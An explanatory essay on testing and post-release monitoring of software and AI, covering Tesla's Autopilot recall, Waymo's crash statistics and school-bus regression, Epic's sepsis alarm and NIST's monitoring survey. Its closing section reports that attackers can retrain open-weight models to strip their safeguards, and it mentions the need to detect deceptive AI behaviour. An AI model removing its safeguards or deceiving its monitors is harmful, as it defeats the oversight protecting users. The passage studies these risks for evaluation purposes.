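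*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), prepared by the research institute RTI for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to count the damage from software faults as well as the repairs. It estimated that these faults cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year and that better testing could save about $22 billion of this. Users bore more than half of the cost, according to Accounting Today's *Software Bugs Cost $59.5 Billion Annually* (2002).

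The $59.5 billion is an extrapolation, though people often quote it as a measurement. RTI estimated a cost of $5.18 billion for two groups of industries, then used the cost per employee to estimate the rest of the economy. More than 90% of the total therefore depends on the assumption that other industries resemble those two groups. The figure is also more than twenty years old, from a time when few companies could update their products over the internet. The most useful part today is how it divides the cost between developers and users, because a developer that doesn't pay for a fault has less reason to look for it.

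### Whether the Autopilot update worked

Replacing an inflator with a sound one of a different design removes the danger. Tesla's task was harder because it had to make drivers pay attention. NHTSA counts a car as repaired once it has the update, so the 98.8% figure doesn't measure how drivers behaved afterwards.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings had in some circumstances been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes. The day it closed that investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the update had adequately fixed the problem.

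In its letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost its grip on a slippery road. In the other five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. The agency's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and new software in how soon the warnings began.

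The remedy included a simpler way to switch on Autopilot, with a single pull of the lever. With this setting, a driver who accidentally cancels the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably. But the setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Software changes are usually easy to reverse, which is normally an advantage, but in this case it let any driver undo part of a safety recall from a menu.

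Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve the problem. In his view, Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy".

The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the test with the covered camera. About 1.8 million cars had the update by then, and some would have crashed even if it had made Autopilot much safer. To find out whether the update helped, NHTSA needed to compare crashes per mile with and without it, and asked Tesla for the mileage. Even that comparison is difficult, because people who install an update promptly may also drive more carefully, and Tesla had released other changes to Autopilot that were meant to reduce crashes. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion since on whether the update fixed the problem.

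### The temptation to release early

Cheap repair changes how much testing a company should do before release. Suppose a carmaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a new feature has a serious fault. Another month of testing would find the fault but cost $5 million. By the figures in the table, delivering a repair to 2 million cars costs $370 million if they need a new part. The expected cost of skipping the month is a tenth of that, $37 million, so the company should keep testing. If a wireless update can repair the fault, delivery costs $3 million and the expected cost falls to $300,000, so the company saves money by releasing the feature now and letting its customers find any fault.

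If the fault would also do $100 million of harm to drivers and pedestrians before the company noticed it, the expected cost of releasing early rises by $10 million, and the month of testing is worth its price again. But the company will count that $10 million only if it expects to pay for the harm through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Otherwise, cheap updates give it a reason to test less than it should.

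Early release is therefore reasonable when the harm is small, the maker learns of it quickly and someone can undo it. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move their cars short distances in car parks with a phone, came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Some cars hit garage doors, gates or parked vehicles, but NHTSA found mostly minor damage at low speed and no reported injuries. A damaged garage door is easy to repair, and its owner will complain. Tesla sent out several updates that improved how the cars detect obstacles. NHTSA closed its investigation of about 2.59 million cars in April 2026, though CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* notes that this wasn't a finding that the feature had no safety defect.

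Autopilot didn't meet these conditions. Some of the crashes killed people, which no later update could undo. The fault was also hard to see, because an inattentive driver usually arrives safely and has nothing to report.

Even when drivers complain, it can take years to establish how dangerous a fault is. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Teslas over reports of unexpected braking. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The investigation took four years, whereas Tesla can send new software to most of its cars within months.

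## Aircraft software and driverless cars: how much testing can prove

A company can't sensibly decide how long to test a product unless it knows how much passing every test would prove. A program that passes 1,000 tests in a row may be perfect, or it may fail once in every 2,000 uses on average, since a program with that failure rate would still pass all 1,000 tests about 61% of the time. The company can't tell from the results which is true, but it can use statistics to put a limit on how unreliable the program is likely to be.

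### The rule of three

Suppose each test has the same chance *p* of failing. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it gives less than a 5% chance that all the tests pass. Since e<sup>−*np*</sup> equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), they can be 95% confident after *n* tests without a failure that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*.

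A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 uses. Supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The rule also works for hours or miles, if the chance of failure is the same in each.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, the test oracle detects every failure and the product doesn't change. CrowdStrike's months of trouble-free releases proved little about the July file because those releases didn't resemble it.

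### One failure in a billion hours

Airliners must meet a far stricter standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a failure preventing safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the service life of all aircraft of one type. That is about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft flying day and night, it would still take 342 years.

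The target is less extreme than it sounds. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

The two researchers also calculated what someone who knows only the test record should expect. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A shorter test can justify the same confidence only if there were already strong reasons to trust the software.

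Testing can still take too long even when engineers use a program's rate of improvement, as they remove its faults, to predict its reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. At that rate of improvement, it would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

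Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures to show that it hasn't.

### How aviation fills the gap

Aircraft makers examine how the software was designed and built until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults, rather than trying to prove the billion-hour figure by testing. The main standard for this work is DO-178C, which sets stricter requirements for software whose failure could do more harm.

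For the most critical software, developers trace each written requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that the program contains no code without a reason. Someone other than the author reviews the results. The tests must show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome. For example, if the engines may reverse their thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

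None of this measures a failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall summing up the standard's previous version roughly as follows: a very low failure probability is required, nobody can prove it, so some other, insufficient method will do. Some readers called this a caricature, while others used the same argument to defend the standard, since regulators can't demand an impossible proof. Littlewood and Strigini also complain, more practically, that the industry collects little evidence on how well its methods work, such as data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

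Bloomfield and Rushby are more favourable, pointing to the safety record of commercial aircraft. They also show how review and testing can support each other. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, a failure-free test makes it likely that the system will run for ten times the length of the test without failing. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin service. The first year's flights then support confidence in the second, when more aircraft are flying. Authorities investigate failures, order repairs and sometimes ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

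### Why machine learning breaks the method

This kind of assurance doesn't suit a neural network that recognises pedestrians. No line of its code deals with a child who steps out from behind a parked van, so no line can be traced to a requirement to detect one. Code coverage is also nearly meaningless, because the program does much the same arithmetic on every image, so a handful of images can exercise almost all of the code.

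Bloomfield and Rushby argue that classical assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how a system works inside. Machine learning developers shape a system's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples and can't explain the result in the necessary detail, so they have to rely on testing, which can't support the strongest claims. For AI that might threaten humanity as a whole, Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest a failure rate of 10<sup>−12</sup>, a thousand times stricter than in aviation.

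Their remedy is to rely on the AI as little as possible. Engineers surround it with guards, simpler programs that check its behaviour while it runs and step in when it is about to do something dangerous. Where possible, they build the guards by conventional methods and certify them in the usual way. Engineers call the use of several such layers defence in depth.

A guard that blocks dangerous commands can greatly reduce the amount of testing a driverless car needs. Suppose the car's neural network gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses at most one in 10,000 of those commands. If the guard is equally likely to miss every kind of danger, the car does something dangerous at most once in 10 million hours. Showing this by testing the whole car would take 30 million hours without a dangerous action. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 hours without a dangerous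 command from the network, and 30,000 staged dangers without a miss by the guard. Many of the staged dangers can be run in simulation.

The weak point is the assumption that the two failures are unrelated. If one in 100 of the network's dangerous commands happens in fog that also blinds the guard, the car does something dangerous about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often as if the failures were unrelated. Butler and Finelli made this objection to aircraft that run several versions of a program and choose an output by vote. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Tests can reveal such a link when it is strong, but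 ruling out a weak one takes as long as testing the whole system.

This problem is awkward for driverless cars because a guard that prevents collisions has to detect what is in front of the car, which usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different methods of perception side by side and narrowing the conditions in which the car may drive, which engineers call the operational design domain. If a car never drives in snow, its maker doesn't have to prove that it is safe in snow, but does have to be sure that it detects snow and stops.

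### How Waymo tested its cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its software relies heavily on machine learning, and Waymo introduced it much more slowly than a web company releases a new feature. Engineers test the software in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small changes, and on closed tracks, where people stage hazards for a real car. On public roads, a trained operator sits behind the wheel at first. If the operator takes over, engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise and learn from any collision the operator prevented.

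*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with such operators. Waymo judged this enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but serious collisions are much rarer. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without a particular kind of crash show only that it happens less than about once in 2 million miles. American drivers have a fatal accident about once in 100 million miles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparison with human drivers as one method among many, and lists the shortage of data on the most severe crashes as a difficulty.

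Waymo then removed the operators and expanded city by city. According to Waymo, by June 2026 its cars had driven 92 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco and 67 million in Los Angeles, but only 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Confidence in a new aircraft grows in a similar way as its fleet expands. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts this approach only if engineers have sound prior reasons for confidence in addition to tests and accumulated experience. Such reasons are harder to establish with machine learning.

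Outsiders can check part of the record because NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says that any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property counts as a crash. Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months under this rule. Many were bumps that a human driver would never report to the police, so the raw number can't be compared with police statistics.

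### The crash comparisons

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early outside comparison, found fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco for Waymo than for human drivers, and far more for its competitor Cruise. This difference shows why each company needs its own figures. By the time the study appeared, Cruise had lost its licence to operate in the city, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

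Larger comparisons of Waymo with human drivers followed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues, the second of which sorted crashes into eleven types. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of another study, which used insurance claims. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published an independent study, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

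| Comparison | Waymo's driverless miles | Compared with | Difference per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Published human crash rates | 55% fewer crashes reported to police, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insured drivers, adjusted for area | 88% fewer claims for damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash rates, by type of crash | 85% fewer serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes |
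| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years | 68% fewer crashes a driver would report to police, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271 million | Police reports and mileage in its areas | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The 2025 percentages come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which describes the study as peer-reviewed. Waymo's own latest figures run to June 2026.

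These differences are too large to be due to chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives IIHS figures of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes. If crashes are independent, chance variation in that count would put the reduction in the crash rate between 60% and 76%.

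The same calculation works for Waymo's figures. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is between about 79% and 85%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the published figures imply about 3, compared with 58 for human drivers, and a reduction of between 85% and 99%. These ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crash count, but not for errors in the estimate of how often human drivers crash.

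Critics have mostly attacked that estimate. Human drivers don't report every minor injury, so Waymo applies a correction of 32% to injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Infobae cites critics who say that a comparison with average cars, many of them old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurance study tested this by comparing Waymo with the newest cars, and the reductions shrank only from 88% to 86% and from 92% to 90%.

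Clubic also notes that the taxis often drive empty between trips, which lowers the injury figures because there are no passengers to injure. This can't explain most of the difference, because the number of crashes that set off an airbag in any of the vehicles depends less on who is inside, and it also fell by 82%.

Averages can hide large differences between places. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Koopman argues, according to Infobae, that dashboards of combined figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage, and nobody can calculate their crash rates without it. IIHS considers the present reporting system inadequate for monitoring a much larger fleet.

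### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move it, a regression that Waymo's tests before release missed.

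Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo sent the corrected software wirelessly to all 3,067 cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete.

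Waymo's safety chief says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If that means 3,000, the 12 citations came from about 21,000 encounters over seven weeks, or one in 1,750. The real rate of violations was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. A test of 100 randomly chosen encounters would miss a one-in-1,750 fault 94% of the time, and Waymo would have needed more than 5,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the fault was rarer than that. Testers could have found the fault in a few runs if they had thought to recreate the exact situation.

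The repair may not have been enough. Blad reports that by January 2026 the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 23 illegal passes, some after the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

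None of this showed up in the crash statistics, which don't count a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA had opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district's cameras were especially useful because they didn't depend on Waymo's software to detect a problem.

Another fault appeared in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 cars. Narrowing the conditions in which the cars may drive made the fleet safer before Waymo had software that could handle floods.

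### Deaths

Waymo can make a statistical claim about injury crashes because it expanded slowly enough to collect data while its fleet was small, and because outsiders had police reports, insurance claims and federal crash reports to compare. Deaths are too rare for an equally firm claim. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so a fleet would need to drive almost 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, at 271 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over the same distance, and Clubic notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

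A large improvement in safety would show up fairly soon. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer fatal accidents than people, they should have about two in a billion miles, where people would have ten. Cars that were only as safe as people would have two or fewer less than 1% of the time. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace would reach a billion in under four years. A 20% improvement would take about 10 billion miles to show, or roughly 50 years.

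All of these calculations depend on Waymo's software staying the same, but the company updates it regularly, and the August 2025 release made it worse in at least one respect. The public may also expect driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's annual road deaths from 3,200 to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused those 320. To show that its cars have a hundred times fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, Waymo would need to drive almost 30 billion miles without a fatal accident, which would take nearly 150 years at its 2026 pace.

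## A hospital sepsis alarm and downloadable models: when the developer cannot see the product in use

Waymo owns its cars, collects data from them and can send them all new software within weeks. Many AI developers have far less contact with their products after release. More than half of American hospitals use medical record software from Epic Systems, which also supplied an alarm for sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the alarm, which had been available for about three years when an outside study found that it missed most cases. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may never learn who uses their models and can't recall downloaded copies.

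### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which used the medical record to calculate a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

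Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect model 100%. Epic reported 76% to 83%. Researchers at Michigan's university hospital found only 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Their study, published in June 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

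| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did better than chance, catching 33% of the cases when choosing 18% of the stays at random would have caught 18%. But it added little to what doctors already did, because only 183 of the patients it caught, 7% of all the cases, had not received antibiotics in time.

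### The doctor's own suspicion

Epic had trained the model to predict which stays hospitals would bill as sepsis, and had set the start of the illness at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so has little use for an alert.

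Engineers call this fault leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the data used to predict it. It can make a useless model look excellent. Suppose a model only checks whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics, and that 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others have an order. Among all pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, only the patient with sepsis has an order in 72%. In another 26%, both patients have one or neither does, and a coin toss picks correctly half the time. The AUC is 72% plus half of 26%, or 85%, which is higher than Epic's own figure, even though the model flags patients only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

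A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured the effect directly. The Epic model's AUC was 87% over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood). The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the last result as no better than a coin toss.

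Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had a poor test oracle because it checked the model's scores against hospital bills and doctors' actions, while hospitals wanted to detect illness that doctors had not yet noticed. More tests against the same measures would have given the same overly favorable result.

### Patients who differ from the training data

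Another weakness was distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Epic built its model on data from three health systems and supplied it to hundreds of hospitals with different patients and practices. A good alarm would be especially valuable in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, but Epic's model did worse there, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

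Patients can also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The cancelled operations could explain why a larger share of the remaining patients set off alerts, but not why the total rose. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

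Slower changes also do harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, which researchers trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied without changes to patients from 2017 to 2019. By the study's estimate, for every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

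### The second version

Epic began developing a new version of the model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The new version replaced the old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and hospitals can tune the model on data from their own past patients.

The largest outside test so far covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that the new version's AUC ranged from 82% to 92% across the four, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. When they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a related blood test, the new version's AUC was still 80% to 90%, so the doctor's suspicion no longer explains most of its accuracy.

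False alarms remain a problem. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

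The result also depends on whether researchers score the model by patient or by prediction. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 86%, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. The AUC was only 62%, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them. The first method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours and have less time to set off a false alarm.

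These hospitals used the untuned version, which probably explains part of the gap between 62% and the 75% to 85% that Wong and colleagues found for individual predictions over 12 hours. Neither study measured whether the alarm saves lives. The best evidence that such alerts can help is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when the alarm flagged them to staff.

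Epic can improve its model, but hospitals decide when to switch. In August 2025, three years after Epic released a new version, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Why a crash report would not reveal the fault

CrowdStrike's failed update stopped computers, but Epic's program ran normally while it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Telemetry on errors and response times would not have revealed the problem, because the program still produced a score every 15 minutes, and a low score for a patient with sepsis looks the same as a low score for a healthy one.

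To find the cases the model missed, hospitals need to know which patients had sepsis, and they may learn this days later or not at all. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition to medical records, they count only patients for whom a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If a patient dies of sepsis that nobody suspected, researchers may not count the case, and so may not count it as one the model missed.

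An alarm can appear less accurate when doctors respond to it successfully. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 20 of those illnesses. The records then show 10 correct alerts out of 100 instead of 30, and the hospital may abandon a good model. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) found in simulations that this effect could cut the apparent share of correct alerts by about 65%. They propose a statistical correction, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. So far, it also handles only one prediction per patient, while a sepsis alarm makes dozens.

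The error can also make the alarm look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, so the alert appears correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, but sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched to the new version.

A hospital could avoid both distortions by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, as in an A/B test. Ansari and colleagues note that this is ethically difficult once doctors rely on the alarm. The Boston hospitals used a safer method. They ran the model silently and compared its scores with what happened to patients before showing any scores to staff. Such silent tests are still uncommon in research. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial from October 2026, notes that most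 articles in the collection it introduces didn't reach that stage.

### What the FDA requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some AI software. US law exempts certain programs that only support a clinician's decision, so the agency doesn't review every prediction tool. It has authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis test that reached an AUC of 81% on patients outside its development data, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*.

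To make it easier to update authorised devices, the FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes later without a new application. It could, for instance, retrain a sepsis model on recent patients, but it couldn't start selling the model as a cancer test. The company should also document each change, according to FDA guidance quoted in *SMART*, a proposed format for describing clinical AI.

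These plans make it easier to fix a fault that someone has already noticed. To find faults, the FDA relies partly on its device reporting system, through which manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. That system is better at catching a pump that stops than a sepsis alarm that fails to sound, because the harm from a missed case looks like the illness itself. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI included a plan for monitoring after release. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians published in August 2026, most clinical AI in use is never systematically re-evaluated, and such work is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory.

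*SMART* gives an example plan in which the hospital checks the model's accuracy every quarter, and tests it again if the AUC falls below 72% or the share of patients with the condition changes by more than 10%. Even this schedule might be too slow in an emergency. In spring 2020, the share of patients setting off sepsis alerts more than doubled within about three weeks.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

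Other organizations also lack good methods for monitoring AI. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey by Rao, Keller and colleagues of the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to a sepsis alarm.

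| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of sepsis cases it catches |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Whether scores arrive every 15 minutes |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | How often nurses dismiss alerts |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Tampering with the records it reads |
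| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether an update stays within the plan the FDA authorised |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people in general? | Deaths from sepsis across all hospitals that use it |

Ordinary crash reports and response times mostly cover the second row. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

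The survey distinguishes gaps, which need more research or attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. The main gap is a lack of trusted standards, and participants said it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Companies also share little information about incidents, and the public incident databases each use their own criteria. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the survey, adds that too little research has been done on how people and AI systems influence each other, as doctors and a sepsis alarm do, and on how to detect deceptive behaviour by AI.

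Barriers to monitoring include cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and competition that rewards quick releases over careful oversight. Human reviewers can't keep up when a product gains users quickly. Standard tools are hard to build because measurements that suit one use may be worthless for another. Privacy is a particular obstacle because the records that would reveal a fault may contain medical or other personal details that a company can't legally share.

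Several basic questions remain open, including who should monitor a system, how often, and how to combine automatic and human checks. The survey by Rao and colleagues found that specialists in 2025 had no agreed way to monitor AI systems in use, although web companies routinely monitor ordinary software. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published findings but didn't test any methods, so their survey can't show which gaps cause the most harm.

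A recurring complaint is that no single company can see everything that happens when a product is in use. A developer may supply a language model to a software firm, which builds it into a product for a hospital. The hospital sees the patients, the software firm sees some of the messages, and the developer may see only what the other two choose to report. When anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine, the developer may not see any of its use.

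### Testing a model before an irreversible release

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger runs on a single powerful graphics processor, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that it could not then add new protections or withdraw access.

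A staged rollout offers little protection with a downloadable model. If OpenAI had given its model to 1% of users first, any of them could have passed it on to everyone else. Rollback fails too, because people who want the old version for a harmful purpose will keep it even if OpenAI publishes a better one. OpenAI also can't tell how many copies of the old version are still in use, whereas carmakers know roughly how many dangerous airbags they still have to replace.

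Before release, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model by retraining it. Developers of open-weight models had usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that an attacker will modify that version. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the human experts.

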